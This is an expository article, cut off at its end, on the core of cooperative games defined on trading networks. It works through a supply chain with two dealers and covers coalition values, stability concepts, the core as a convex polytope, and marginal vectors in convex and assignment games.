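# The core of cooperative market games on trading networks

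## What surplus does a trading network create?

The core is a concept from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of agents can achieve by agreement. In a market, the core is the set of ways to share the gains from trade that no group could improve on by trading only among its own members. The question of how to share the gains arises wherever participants trade in pairs and agree on a price for each trade, as in supply chains, labour markets and the over-the-counter markets where banks trade securities directly with one another. Economists model such a market as a trading network, which consists of a set of agents and a set of possible trades, each between one seller and one buyer. How the gains can be shared depends on how large they are, so the model starts with their size.

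Successive models have loosened the restrictions on who may trade with whom. *The assignment game I* (Shapley and Shubik, 1971) studies a housing market in which each seller owns one house and each buyer wants one, so nobody makes more than one trade. *Job Matching, Coalition Formation, and Gross Substitutes* (Kelso and Crawford, 1982) studies a labour market in which a firm may hire many workers, provided that it regards them as substitutes for one another. Both models divide the market into two sides. *Stability and Competitive Equilibrium in Trading Networks* (Hatfield, Kominers and colleagues, 2013) removes this division, so an agent may buy in some trades and sell in others, and a good can pass through many hands. *Decentralized Trading Networks* (Finster, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) defines a cooperative game on this network and studies how the game's core limits the sharing of the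 surplus.

The used-car market cannot be split into a side that sells and a side that buys, because dealers buy from and sell to each other. Franchised dealers in the United States sold 15.6 million used cars in 2011, 6.9 million of them to other dealers, according to industry figures that Hatfield and colleagues cite. A BMW dealer who takes a Lexus in part exchange may do better by selling it to a Lexus dealer, who has the right mechanics and can certify the car. The Lexus dealer has the same reason to sell a BMW to the BMW dealer, so each is both a supplier and a customer of the other.

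### Agents, trades and valuations

A trading network has a finite set N of agents and a finite set Ω of possible trades. Each trade specifies its seller, its buyer and every other term of the deal except the price. In a diagram, the agents are points and each trade is an arrow from seller to buyer. Two agents can have several arrows between them, in either direction. For example, if a firm could hire the same worker for any of three jobs, each job is a separate trade. A supplier who could ship five units to a customer has five possible trades with that customer. Each trade either happens or does not, so quantity is represented only by the number of trades that happen.

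An agent's valuation is the money value it puts on each set of its own trades, before payments. For a buyer, this is usually what the goods are worth to it, and for a seller, it is usually a cost, written as a negative number. The valuation applies to whole sets because the value of one trade can depend on the others. A second car is worth less to most households than the first, and buying flour is worth little to a baker who doesn't also sell bread.

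Some sets of trades are impossible for an agent to carry out. A baker cannot deliver bread without buying flour, so the model assigns the value minus infinity to the set "sell bread, buy no flour". No finite payment can offset an infinite loss, so the baker never chooses that set. Older models did not allow for such sets. Kelso and Crawford assumed that every firm finds every set of workers acceptable, which rules out a producer who needs a particular input before it can make anything. Minus infinity can also represent a rule of the market. *Who Benefits from a Multi-Cloud Market?* (Wasserkrug and Osogami, 2023) models customers who rent computing power and must stay with a single provider, so any set of trades that involves two providers has value minus infinity for them.

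The dealer in used cars has a more complicated valuation. In Hatfield and colleagues' example, the dealer buys a set of cars and agrees to fill a set of customer requests. It pairs each car with a request that the car fits, and each pair has its own cost of inspection, repair and cleaning. The dealer's valuation of these trades together is minus the cost of the cheapest complete pairing. If no complete pairing exists, because the dealer is a car short or has an Accord when the customer asked for a Camry, the valuation is minus infinity.

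By convention, every agent values not trading at 0, so valuations measure what trade adds. This doesn't restrict the model, because subtracting the same amount from all of an agent's values leaves its ranking of options unchanged. In an example from Wasserkrug and Osogami, a customer values the completion of two computing tasks at 130 and could run both on its own machines for 120, so it is 10 ahead without trading. If a provider does both tasks for 60, the customer ends with 70. Subtracting 10 from all of the customer's values makes not trading worth 0 and the deal worth 60.

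### Why prices drop out of the total

Each trade that happens has a price, which the buyer pays to the seller. An agent's utility is its valuation plus what it receives minus what it pays. If Ψ is the set of trades that happen, Ψᵢ the part of it that involves agent i, and $p_\omega$ the price of trade ω, then

$$u_i(\Psi, p) = v_i(\Psi_i) + \sum_{\omega \in \Psi,\ i\ \text{sells}} p_\omega \; - \sum_{\omega \in \Psi,\ i\ \text{buys}} p_\omega .$$

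Economists call this form quasi-linear. Money is added directly to the value of an agent's trades, so an extra dollar raises the agent's utility by the same amount whatever it trades and however much money it already has.

Now add up the utilities of all the agents. Every price in the sum appears exactly twice, once with a plus sign for the seller and once with a minus sign for the buyer, and the two cancel:

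$$\sum_{i \in N} u_i(\Psi, p) = \sum_{i \in N} v_i(\Psi_i).$$

The right-hand side is the social welfare of Ψ, the sum of all agents' valuations for the trades that happen, and contains no prices. The choice of trades therefore determines the total, and the prices determine each agent's share. In the housing market of Shapley and Shubik, a seller who values a house at c and sells it at price p gains p − c, and a buyer who values it at h gains h − p. Together they gain h − c at any price, because the price is "merely an internal transfer" between them.

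An efficient allocation is a set of trades with the highest possible social welfare. One always exists because there are finitely many sets of trades, and its welfare is never below 0 because the agents could always do nothing. Picking the best deals first may not find one. Shapley and Shubik give an example of a small market with three sellers and three buyers, in which the gain from each possible pair is as follows.

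| | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 | Buyer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Seller 2 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Seller 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The most profitable pair is seller 2 with buyer 2, worth 9. If they trade, the other four agents can add at most 5, for a total of 14. The efficient allocation instead pairs seller 1 with buyer 2, seller 2 with buyer 3 and seller 3 with buyer 1, for a total of 8 + 6 + 2 = 16. It is unique here, but in another three-by-three market four allocations tie for the highest total, so it is safer in general to say "an efficient allocation" than "the efficient allocation".

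### A supply chain with two dealers

A market with four agents can show most of what follows from the model. Producer P can make one unit of a good at a cost of 2. Dealer D1 can handle the unit at a cost of 1, and dealer D2 can handle it at a cost of 3. Buyer B values one unit at 10. P can sell only to a dealer, and B can buy only from a dealer, so there are four possible trades: P to D1, P to D2, D1 to B, and D2 to B.

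P values either of its trades at −2 and both together at minus infinity, because it can make only one unit. D1 values buying from P and selling to B at −1, and doing just one of the two at minus infinity. D2's valuation has the same form, with −3 in place of −1. B values either of its trades, or both together, at 10, since it has no use for a second unit.

Four possible trades make sixteen sets of trades, counting the empty one. In twelve of them at least one dealer buys without selling or sells without buying, so their social welfare is minus infinity. A thirteenth uses both dealers and would need two units from P. That leaves three candidates:

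- No trade at all yields 0.
- The route through D1 yields 10 − 2 − 1 = 7.
- The route through D2 yields 10 − 2 − 3 = 5.

The efficient allocation goes through D1 and yields a surplus of 7, and D2 makes no trade. If D2's handling cost were also 1, both routes would yield 7 and the market would have two efficient allocations. Finster and colleagues use a market like this, with one seller, one buyer and two dealers who have no costs, where the surplus is 3 whichever dealer handles the good.

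Suppose P sells to D1 at a price of 5 and D1 sells to B at 7. P then gains 5 − 2 = 3, D1 gains 7 − 5 − 1 = 1, and B gains 10 − 7 = 3. Now suppose instead that D1 bargains harder, buying the unit at 4 and selling it at 9. The trades and costs are the same, but most of the surplus now goes to D1.

| Agent | Prices 5 and 7 | Prices 4 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Producer P | 3 | 2 |
| Dealer D1 | 1 | 4 |
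| Dealer D2 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer B | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 7 |

Any prices for these two trades give the same total surplus. If the first price is p and the second is q, P gains p − 2, D1 gains q − p − 1 and B gains 10 − q, which add up to 7. Conversely, any split of the 7 among P, D1 and B can be achieved by setting p to P's share plus 2 and q to 10 minus B's share. Some of these splits leave a participant worse off than not trading. At p = 1, for example, the producer sells below cost. Efficiency alone does not exclude such splits, because it depends only on the total. The two trades with D2 may also have prices, as offers that nobody accepts, but these prices affect no one's utility. They matter only in a competitive equilibrium, which requires a price for every possible trade.

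This arithmetic assumes transferable utility, which means that one agent can give up some utility and another can gain exactly that amount, because both measure it in the same money. Shapley and Shubik split the assumption into two parts: utility is the same thing as money, and any agent may pay any other. They find the first part easiest to defend in open markets with many traders, who often handle other people's money. The second part allows payments to third parties, which prices do not. For example, P and B could pay D2 although D2 handles nothing. Transferable utility makes it reasonable to look for the largest total first and argue about shares afterwards. If a new set of trades raises social welfare, the agents can use payments among themselves to restore everyone's old utility and split the increase equally, which leaves them all better off. Wasserkrug and Osogami prove that in cloud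 computing, whenever lifting the single-provider rule raises the highest possible welfare, some set of trades with payments that sum to zero leaves every customer and every provider strictly better off. They also found cases where some customers lose from the change if no coordinator arranges those payments.

The assumption fails when some of the money a buyer pays does not reach the seller. With a 10 per cent tax on every price in the supply chain, prices of 5 and 7 lead to a tax of 1.2 and leave the agents 5.8 to share, while prices of 4 and 9 lead to a tax of 1.3 and leave 5.7. The size of the surplus now depends on the prices, so it can no longer be separated from how the surplus is divided. In *Trading networks with frictions*, Fleiner, Jagadeesan and colleagues analyse networks with transaction taxes, bargaining costs and incomplete markets, and find that even competitive equilibria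 can then be inefficient. The cooperative game of Finster and colleagues has no such frictions, so every dollar a buyer pays reaches the seller.

Without a tax, the agents in the supply chain can divide the surplus of 7 in infinitely many ways, but a group can reject a division if its members would do better by trading among themselves. Under the second price list, P and B get 3 in total, while the idle route through D2 would yield 5, so the three agents on that route could all gain by using it. Under the first list, P and B already get 6, which is more than that route would yield, so they have no reason to switch. The question is which divisions of the 7 no group would reject.

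## How is the core defined?

To define the core, Finster and colleagues turn the market into a cooperative game, which consists of the set of agents and a number for each coalition. A coalition is any non-empty group of agents, from a single agent to the whole market, and its number is the most its members could earn without outside help.

### What a coalition can earn

Take a coalition C and delete everyone else from the market, together with every trade that involves someone else. The trades that remain, written Ω with the subscript C, are those whose seller and buyer both belong to C. The value of the coalition is the highest social welfare that its members can reach with these trades:

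$$w(C) = \max_{\Phi \subseteq \Omega_C} \sum_{i \in C} v_i(\Phi_i).$$

Prices cancel within a coalition, as they do in the market as a whole. The value w(N) of the set N of all agents is the surplus of an efficient allocation. A lone agent has a value of 0, because every trade needs two parties and not trading is worth 0. No coalition has a negative value, since its members can always choose not to trade.

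The function w is superadditive, which means that two groups with no member in common can do at least as well together as apart:

$$w(C \cup D) \ge w(C) + w(D).$$

To see why, let Φ be a best set of trades for C and Ψ a best set for D. The merged coalition can carry out both sets. Because C and D share no members, every agent makes the same trades as before and values them the same. The merged coalition is therefore worth at least w(C) + w(D), and trades between the two groups may add more. Since a lone agent is worth 0, adding a member never lowers a coalition's worth.

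In the supply chain with two dealers, the four agents form fifteen coalitions, and only three of them can earn anything.

| Coalition | Best trades | Value w |
|---|---|---|
| P, D1, B | P to D1, D1 to B | 7 |
| P, D1, D2, B | P to D1, D1 to B | 7 |
| P, D2, B | P to D2, D2 to B | 5 |
| Each of the other twelve | none | 0 |

Each of the other twelve coalitions lacks the producer, the buyer or both dealers. In the housing market of Shapley and Shubik, the values of buyer-seller pairs determine the value of every coalition, because a larger coalition can do no better than split into pairs and pool the profit. Pair values are not enough in the supply chain, where every pair of agents is worth 0 and the smallest coalition with a positive value has three members.

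### The two requirements

A payoff vector x gives the final utility of each agent, and x(C) is the total for the members of C. The core is the set of payoff vectors that meet two requirements:

- Efficiency: x(N) = w(N).
- Coalition constraints: x(C) ≥ w(C) for every coalition C.

Efficiency rules out payoffs that total more than 7 in the supply chain, because no set of trades creates more than that. It also rules out payoffs that total less than 7. If the good went through D2 and the agents shared 5, they could switch to D1 and all gain from the extra 2. The constraint for the coalition of all agents, x(N) ≥ w(N), already excludes such waste, so efficiency adds only that the agents cannot share more than they create.

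The coalition constraints rule out any division that leaves some group with less than it could earn by itself. A single agent must receive at least 0, which excludes the deal in which the producer sold below cost. Camacho, Gonçalves-Dosantos and Sánchez-Soriano (2025), in *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games*, present the definition as three levels of stability: efficiency, individual rationality (no agent gets less than it could alone), and the same condition for every group. The split of 2 for P, 4 for D1, 0 for D2 and 1 for B, which resulted from prices of 4 and 9, meets the first two levels but not the third.

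A payoff vector violates a coalition's constraint exactly when that coalition can make all its members strictly better off. Suppose first that x(C) < w(C). The members of C can carry out their best trades, which create w(C), and pay one another so that each member i ends with

$$x_i + \frac{w(C) - x(C)}{|C|},$$

where |C| is the number of members. These payoffs add up to w(C), so the coalition can afford them, and each is higher than the old payoff. For the converse, suppose that the members can secure payoffs yᵢ > xᵢ by trading among themselves. Their payments cancel, so the new payoffs add up to the social welfare of their trades, which is at most w(C). Hence x(C) < y(C) ≤ w(C), and x violates the constraint.

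At prices of 4 and 9, for example, P, D2 and B together get 2 less than the value they can produce by trading among themselves, so each can gain ⅔. If P sells to D2 at 4⅔ and D2 sells to B at 8⅓, P gets 2⅔, D2 gets ⅔ and B gets 1⅔.

Finster and colleagues use a slightly different test for market outcomes, in which no member of the coalition may lose and at least one must gain. When money can be transferred freely, the two tests are equivalent, because a member who gains can give a little of the gain to each of the others.

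Economists often say that such a coalition "blocks" the division. Shapley and Shubik call this word misleading and prefer "improve upon", because the core depends on what a coalition can do, not on what it can prevent. All the sellers in their housing market could together stop every sale, but their coalition is worth 0, so its constraint adds nothing to the individual ones. Similarly, the producer P can halt the whole supply chain, but the only constraint on P alone is a payoff of at least 0.

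### The core of the supply chain

The table of values is enough to work out the core. The four payoffs add up to 7. P, D1 and B must together get at least 7, which leaves at most 0 for D2, and D2 cannot get less than 0, so D2 gets exactly 0. P, D2 and B must together get at least 5. Since D2 gets nothing, P and B must have that 5 between them, and at most 2 remains for D1. The core therefore consists of all payoffs with

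$$x_{D2} = 0, \qquad x_P + x_B \ge 5, \qquad x_{D1} = 7 - x_P - x_B, \qquad x_P,\ x_{D1},\ x_B \ge 0.$$

Every payoff vector of this form satisfies the remaining constraints, because the other twelve coalitions are worth 0 and no payoff is negative. The split from prices of 5 and 7, which gives 3 to P, 1 to D1 and 3 to B, is in the core.

The conditions amount to limits on D1's margin, which is its selling price minus its buying price. In the core, this margin is at least 1, D1's handling cost, and at most 3, D2's handling cost. If D1 kept more than 3, P and B could do better by trading through D2. If the two dealers had the same cost, neither could make a profit. In the example of Finster and colleagues, both dealers have zero cost, and the seller and the buyer share the whole surplus of 3.

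D2 earns nothing, but its presence limits what D1 can take. Without D2, the three remaining agents could divide the 7 in any way that gave nobody less than 0, so D1 could take all of it. Shapley and Shubik raise the same point about the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's invented horse market. One buyer never gets a horse, but this buyer's willingness to pay up to $21 sets the lowest price in the core. If the buyer left, that price would drop to $20 and the sellers would probably lose. Shapley and Shubik ask what this service to the sellers is worth, since the buyer gets 0 in the core, and conclude that the core is not a satisfactory basis for a theory of bargaining.

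The definition does not require fairness. The core of the supply chain includes the division in which P gets 7 and everyone else gets 0. The lecture notes *The Core* give an example with two agents who can earn 5 each alone or 20 in total together. Their positions are identical, but the core includes a split of 5 and 15 as well as an equal split.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of the core is older than game theory. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth studied traders who can drop their agreements and make new ones, and looked for the "final settlements" that no group of traders would want to renegotiate. In *Cooperative Games* (2007), Serrano treats this as the first proposal of the core and credits Donald Gillies with rediscovering it for game theory.

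Game theorists at Princeton rediscovered the core in the early 1950s. According to *Contextualizing "Edgeworth Market Games"* (Gordon, 2000), Gillies discussed the core in a 1953 doctoral thesis, and Lloyd Shapley developed it as a solution in its own right in lectures that autumn. Martin Shubik, the economist in their circle, noticed that Edgeworth had already had the idea. Shubik's "Edgeworth Market Games" (1959) showed that the core of a trading game is the same as the contract curve Edgeworth had derived.

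Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the core. The American Economic Association's profile *Lloyd Shapley, Distinguished Fellow 2007* says that Shapley and Gillies are commonly credited together. Blume, in *A short and nice survey of Loyd Shapley contributions*, traces the modern core to Gillies's thesis and to notes that Shapley wrote in 1952. Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, argues that Shapley was the first to define it as a solution, in 1955. The disagreement seems to depend partly on whether credit requires only describing the set or also proposing it as an answer to how a game ends.

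### What the definition assumes

The coalition constraints describe real threats only if coalitions can make binding agreements. P, D2 and B must be able to rely on one another to deliver and to pay. Serrano contrasts this with non-cooperative game theory, in which agents can reach only agreements they would keep out of self-interest. The members must also be able to find each other and negotiate. Shapley and Shubik mention that groups may fail to use their bargaining power because of sanctions against collusion, barriers to communication and the cost of bargaining. Such obstacles could keep P and B from approaching D2, and D1 could then keep a payoff of 4.

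The members of a coalition must also be able to transfer money freely among themselves. In *On Market Games*, Shapley and Shubik (1968) assume an ideal money with no transfer costs. The proof above uses this assumption when it divides the gain equally among the members.

A coalition can be assigned a single value only if outsiders do not affect what it can earn. This holds in the trading network model because each agent's valuation depends only on its own trades. It can fail in real markets. For example, a shop that stocks a new phone earns less if the shop across the street stocks it too, so the value of a coalition that includes the first shop but not the second depends on what the second does. In such cases, economists give each coalition a value for every way the outsiders might group themselves.

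Finally, the agents must know one another's valuations. Suppose P and B believe D2's handling cost is 6. They would expect the route through D2 to yield only 2, less than the 3 they already have at prices of 4 and 9, so they would see no reason to switch. D2 could correct them, but it also has a motive to overstate its cost to get a better price. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026) surveys games in which the values of coalitions are uncertain.

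### Whether a threat has to last

Under the definition of the core, a coalition can object to any division it can improve upon, even if the coalition itself would soon break up. Ray (1989), in *Credible Coalitions and the Core*, compares such objections to empty threats in non-cooperative games and proves that the core stays the same if only credible coalitions can object. Every single agent is credible, and a larger coalition is credible if it has some division of its value that no credible coalition inside it can improve upon.

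To prove this, suppose that a coalition S can improve on a division but is not credible. Then, whatever its members agree on, some credible coalition T inside S can do better. The members of T gain when S improves on the original division and gain again when they leave S, so T could have made a credible objection to the original division directly.

In the supply chain, suppose that nobody trades and everyone has 0. All four agents could agree on payoffs of 2 for P, 3 for D1, 1 for D2 and 1 for B. This agreement would not last, because P, D1 and B could drop D2 and share its 1 among themselves. But those three could have objected to the lack of trade without D2.

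Ray's test considers only groups inside the objecting coalition, but an agent left outside can also make a new offer. When P, D2 and B agree on payoffs of 2⅔, ⅔ and 1⅔, D1 is left with nothing. It could win P and B back by offering them 2.8 and 1.8 and keeping 2.4, so the agreement with D2 would not last. However, D1 would not recover its payoff of 4, because D2 can outbid it as long as P and B have less than 5 between them. The bidding can stop only once P and B have at least 5, so D2's threat limits D1's payoff even though D2 ends up with nothing.

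John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proposed an older solution, the stable set, which takes such later moves into account. No coalition would move from one division in a stable set to another, but from any division outside the set some coalition would move to one inside it. Ray and Vohra (2017), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set*, say that this gives deviations a credibility they lack in the core. Their claim is compatible with Ray's earlier theorem, which dealt only with further deviations inside the objecting coalition. However, this test is stricter, and a market may have no stable set even if it has a core. *On Market Games* describes such a market with ten traders.

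Another approach is the bargaining set, which consists of the divisions that face no justified objection. In the version that *Cooperative games with uncertainty* attributes to Davis and Maschler, agent i objects to agent j by proposing a coalition that includes i, excludes j and makes all its members better off. The objection is justified if j has no counter-objection. The bargaining set always contains the core, because no objection can be made to a division in the core, and it may also contain other divisions.

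*On bargaining sets of supplier-firm-buyer games* (Atay and Solymosi, 2018) proves that the bargaining set equals the core when suppliers and buyers trade through middlemen in groups of three. The supply chain with two dealers has this form. If P objects to D1's payoff of 4, D1 cannot answer, because a counter-proposal would have to exclude P and no coalition can earn anything without P. But *A many-to-one job market* (2024) shows that the bargaining set can be larger than the core when a firm hires several workers. Some divisions outside the core can then survive because every objection to them can be answered.

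Outsiders may even deter a coalition from objecting. *Spoilers, Blocking Coalitions, and the Core* (Platt, 2008) gives an example with three agents who currently get 1, 4 and 1. Agents 1 and 3 could leave and get 2 each, which would reduce agent 2 to 0. But agents 2 and 3 could get 3 each. The agents make one proposal each, in order, and a coalition forms only if all its members propose the same thing. If agent 1 proposed to leave with agent 3, agent 2 would lure agent 3 away and agent 1 would end with 0. Agent 1 foresees this and does not propose it, so the current division persists although it is outside the core.

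This outcome depends on the rules of negotiation. Serrano describes a procedure by Perry and Reny in which anyone may speak at any time and a coalition leaves as soon as its members agree. When the game and all its smaller versions have non-empty cores, a class of self-enforcing outcomes of this procedure coincides with the core. Platt concludes that a procedure leads to all core divisions and no others only if it restrains outsiders or ensures that a coalition's departure does not harm them. In the supply chain, D1 would like to be a spoiler but cannot lure either P or B away from the other, because it can earn nothing without both.

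## Why is the core a convex polytope?

In the supply chain, the divisions of the 7 that no group would reject form a quadrilateral. This is a convex polytope, a bounded region with flat faces and no dents. The core of every cooperative game is a convex polytope, unless it is empty. Its shape shows which compromises between stable divisions are also stable, and how much money can move from one agent to another before some group objects.

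### From inequalities to a polytope

With n agents, a payoff vector is a point in n-dimensional space. The efficiency requirement, x(N) = w(N), is one linear equation. Each coalition constraint, x(C) ≥ w(C), is a linear inequality, satisfied by the points on a flat boundary and on one side of it. There are 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, but efficiency already covers the coalition of all agents, so at most 2ⁿ − 2 inequalities remain.

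The core is the set of points that satisfy the equation and all of these inequalities. Because these constraints are linear and there are finitely many of them, the core is a polyhedron. It is closed (it includes its boundary) because a coalition that gets exactly its value cannot improve on the division.

Some polyhedra extend for ever in some direction, so the last step is to show that the core does not. Agent i gets at least 0, the value of a lone agent. The other agents together get at least w(N∖{i}), and efficiency leaves agent i with the remainder:

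$$0 \le x_i \le w(N) - w(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

The core therefore fits inside a box, and a bounded polyhedron is a polytope. In the supply chain, the upper limits are 7 for P, 2 for D1, 0 for D2 and 7 for B. The proof works for any cooperative game with transferable utility. If an agent's value alone is not 0, that value replaces 0 in the proof. The core may still be empty, since the inequalities may contradict one another.

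Convexity means that any average of two stable divisions is stable. Suppose x and y are in the core and t is a number between 0 and 1. For every coalition C, the mixture z = tx + (1 − t)y satisfies

$$z(C) = t\,x(C) + (1-t)\,y(C) \ge t\,w(C) + (1-t)\,w(C) = w(C),$$

and for the coalition of all agents the inequality becomes an equality. If P proposes taking all 7 and B proposes a split of 0 for P, 2 for D1 and 5 for B, they can meet halfway at 3½, 1 and 2½ without giving any group a reason to leave.

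The core's convexity depends on utility being linear in money. Núñez and Rafels, in *A Survey on Assignment Markets*, describe a model by Demange and Gale in which each agent makes at most one trade but may value an extra dollar differently at different levels of wealth. Stable divisions still exist in that model, but the core may not be convex, because the average of two prices no longer gives each agent the average of their utilities at those prices.

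### The trapezoid

D2 gets 0 everywhere in the core of the supply chain, so a drawing needs only the payoffs of P, D1 and B. The ways to split 7 among three agents, with nobody below 0, form an equilateral triangle. At each corner of the triangle, one agent takes everything. Place D1's corner at the top and cut the triangle along the horizontal line where D1 gets 2. The part below the cut is the core, a trapezoid with four edges:

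| Edge | Endpoints (P, D1, B) | Constraint that holds with equality |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | (7, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 7) | D1 gets at least 0 |
| Top | (5, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 5) | P, D2 and B together get at least 5 |
| P's side | (7, 0, 0) and (5, 2, 0) | B gets at least 0 |
| B's side | (0, 0, 7) and (0, 2, 5) | P gets at least 0 |

With four agents there are fourteen inequalities. Four define the core's edges, two fix D2's payoff at 0, and the other eight are redundant.

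The piece above the cut is a smaller triangle with sides of 5 instead of 7, so it has 25/49 of the original area. The idle dealer therefore excludes slightly more than half of the divisions that the other three could otherwise have agreed on. The split from prices of 4 and 9, with 4 for D1, lies in the excluded triangle, and the split from prices of 5 and 7 lies in the middle of the remaining trapezoid.

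Edelman, Van der Linden and Weymark (2019), in *The Core of a Transferable Utility Game*, describe the same polytope as an intersection of simpler ones. Suppose an agent can form any coalition it belongs to, keeping the coalition's value but paying the other members their payoffs. A division of the whole surplus with no negative payoffs is in the core exactly when no agent would find any coalition more profitable than the whole market. This equivalence holds whenever adding members never lowers a coalition's value, as in a trading network.

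At payoffs of 2 for P, 4 for D1, 0 for D2 and 1 for B, D2 would do better by forming a coalition with P and B, which is worth 5. After paying them 3 in total, D2 would keep 2, compared with 0 in the whole market. At payoffs of 3, 1, 0 and 3, D2 would have to pay P and B 6, so it would lose money on the same coalition. For each agent, the divisions at which it can't gain by forming a smaller coalition in this way make up a polytope. D1's polytope is the whole triangle, and D2's contains only divisions that give D1 at most 2. These two polytopes overlap in the trapezoid, and the polytopes for P and B don't shrink it further.

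### How many dimensions it has

The core has dimension at most |I| − 1, where |I| is the number of agents, because the efficiency equation fixes the last payoff once the others are known. Edelman and colleagues state this limit, but Finster and colleagues incorrectly call the core an |I|-dimensional polytope.

Often the limit is lower still. Suppose the trades in an efficient allocation divide the agents into k groups, with two agents in the same group if a chain of trades connects them. An agent that makes no trade forms its own group. Each group can carry out its trades without the others, so it is worth at least the surplus it produces. These surpluses add up to w(N), and by superadditivity the groups' values cannot add up to more, so each group is worth exactly the surplus it produces.

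In the core, each group must get at least its value. Since the payoffs also add up to w(N), no group can get more than its value without leaving another group short. Every group therefore gets exactly its value, and money can move within a group but not between groups. With k groups, this gives k separate equations instead of one, so the dimension is at most n − k. In the supply chain, the groups are {P, D1, B} and {D2}, so the dimension is at most 4 − 2 = 2, which is the dimension of the trapezoid.

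The same argument reproduces a result of Shapley and Shubik. If a housing market has m sellers and n buyers and as many of them trade as possible, each trading pair is a group and each remaining agent is a group of one. The core's dimension is then at most the smaller of m and n. Shapley and Shubik show that the core typically reaches this dimension. In their example with three sellers and three buyers, the core has three dimensions, while the set of all efficient divisions has five.

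Ties between efficient allocations make the core flatter, because every efficient allocation imposes its own equations. If D2's handling cost were also 1, each dealer would be idle in one efficient allocation and get 0, so the trapezoid would collapse to its bottom edge. In Shapley and Shubik's three-by-three market, which has four efficient allocations, two of the three sellers and two of the three buyers are each idle in some efficient allocation and must get 0. The other seller and buyer get 2 each, so the core is a single point.

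Böhm-Bawerk's horse market has eighteen traders but only a one-dimensional core. The horses are identical, so any of the five active buyers can take any of the five horses sold, and all five sales have the same price, between $21 and $21.50. Shapley and Shubik note that if the buyers valued different horses slightly differently, the dimension could jump from one to five, but the core would stay very thin. The dimension is therefore a poor guide to how much room there is for bargaining.

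### A convex core and a convex game

A core is always convex, but a game is convex only if an agent adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it. Written for any two coalitions S and T, with the empty set worth 0, the condition is

$$w(S \cup T) + w(S \cap T) \ge w(S) + w(T).$$

The supply chain fails this test. D1 adds 7 to the coalition of P and B, which earns nothing without a dealer, but adds only 2 if D2 is already in the coalition. Finster and colleagues give a smaller example, in which two sellers compete for one buyer and either sale is worth 1. Each seller adds 1 to a coalition of the buyer alone, but nothing to a coalition of the buyer and the other seller.

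According to *Assignment games with population monotonic allocation schemes* (2022), an assignment game is convex only if the market splits into separate pairs, so that no agent has an alternative partner. The core is then a box, because each pair divides its gain independently of the others. Shapley and Shubik obtain this case by assuming that each buyer would accept only one particular horse.

Convex games matter here because the corners of their cores are known. Suppose the agents arrive one at a time and each receives the value it adds to those already present. The resulting payoffs form the marginal vector for that order of arrival. Lloyd Shapley's *Cores of convex games* (1971) establishes that the corners of a convex game's core are exactly the game's marginal vectors. Oyama (2023) gives a short proof in *Cores of Convex Games*.

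The first part shows that every marginal vector is in the core. Take any coalition C. When a member of C arrives, the agents already present include all the members of C who came earlier, and perhaps others. By convexity, the new arrival adds at least as much value as it would to those earlier members alone. Summing over the members of C shows that together they get at least w(C).

Each marginal vector is also a corner of the core. It gives the first agent exactly that agent's value, the first two agents exactly their joint value, and so on up to the whole market. If the vector were the midpoint of two other divisions in the core, both would have to satisfy these equations, since neither can give any of these groups less than its value. But the equations determine the payoffs one after another, so only the marginal vector satisfies them all.

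We still need to show that the core has no other corners. A coalition is tight at a core division if it gets exactly its value. In a convex game, the union of two tight coalitions is tight, and so is their overlap if they have one. Consider a longest possible chain of tight coalitions, each inside the next, ending with the whole market. If each step adds one agent, the division is a marginal vector. If a step adds agents i and j together, no tight coalition can contain one without the other, because we could use that coalition to lengthen the chain. A small enough payment between i and j in either direction then keeps the division in the core, so the original division is the midpoint of two other core divisions and not a corner.

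Without D2, the supply chain is a convex game. Whoever arrives last among P, D1 and B completes the chain and gets 7, and these three marginal vectors are the corners of the triangle. With D2, there are twenty-four orders of arrival, which produce six different vectors:

| Example of an order | P | D1 | D2 | B | Number of orders | In the core? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1, B, P, D2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | Yes |
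| D1, P, B, D2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 8 | Yes |
| D2, B, P, D1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| D2, P, B, D1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| P, B, D1, D2 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | No |
| P, B, D2, D1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 | No |

In the two orders that lead to the fifth row, D1 arrives when P and B have no other dealer and gets the whole surplus. The resulting vector is outside the core because D2 is also available in the full game. The four vectors in the core are the corners of the trapezoid. *A many-to-one job market* notes that, in any game, a marginal vector that lies in the core is a corner of it.

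The converse can fail when the game is not convex. The lecture notes *The Core* contain an example in which agents 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, 0 and 1 alone. Agents 1 and 2 together are worth 4, agents 1 and 3 worth 3, agents 2 and 3 worth 5, and all three worth 8. The core is a pentagon with corners (1, 3, 4), (1, 5, 2), (2, 5, 1), (3, 4, 1) and (3, 1, 4). The first four are marginal vectors, but no order of arrival produces (3, 1, 4). The two orders that begin with agent 2 produce (4, 0, 4) and (3, 0, 5), both outside the core.

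*The core of games on ordered structures and graphs* (2013) gives the general result that every core division is a weighted average of marginal vectors, so these vectors still enclose the core. In the pentagon, (3, 1, 4) is such an average but not a marginal vector itself.

### Corners and lattice in the assignment game

The corners of assignment-game cores are much better understood, although few of these games are convex. Núñez and Rafels report a theorem by Hamers and co-authors that every corner is a marginal vector. The survey also gives an example small enough to draw, in which two buyers and two sellers can make the following gains.

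| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Buyer 2 | 2 | 4 |

The efficient allocation pairs buyer 1 with seller 1 and buyer 2 with seller 2, for a total of 10. If the buyers get u₁ and u₂, the sellers get 6 − u₁ and 4 − u₂, so the buyers' payoffs are enough to describe the core. In the core, neither of the other two buyer-seller pairs can gain by trading together, so u₁ − u₂ must be between 1 and 4. Together with 0 ≤ u₁ ≤ 6 and 0 ≤ u₂ ≤ 4, this gives a pentagon with corners (1, 0), (4, 0), (6, 2), (6, 4) and (5, 4).

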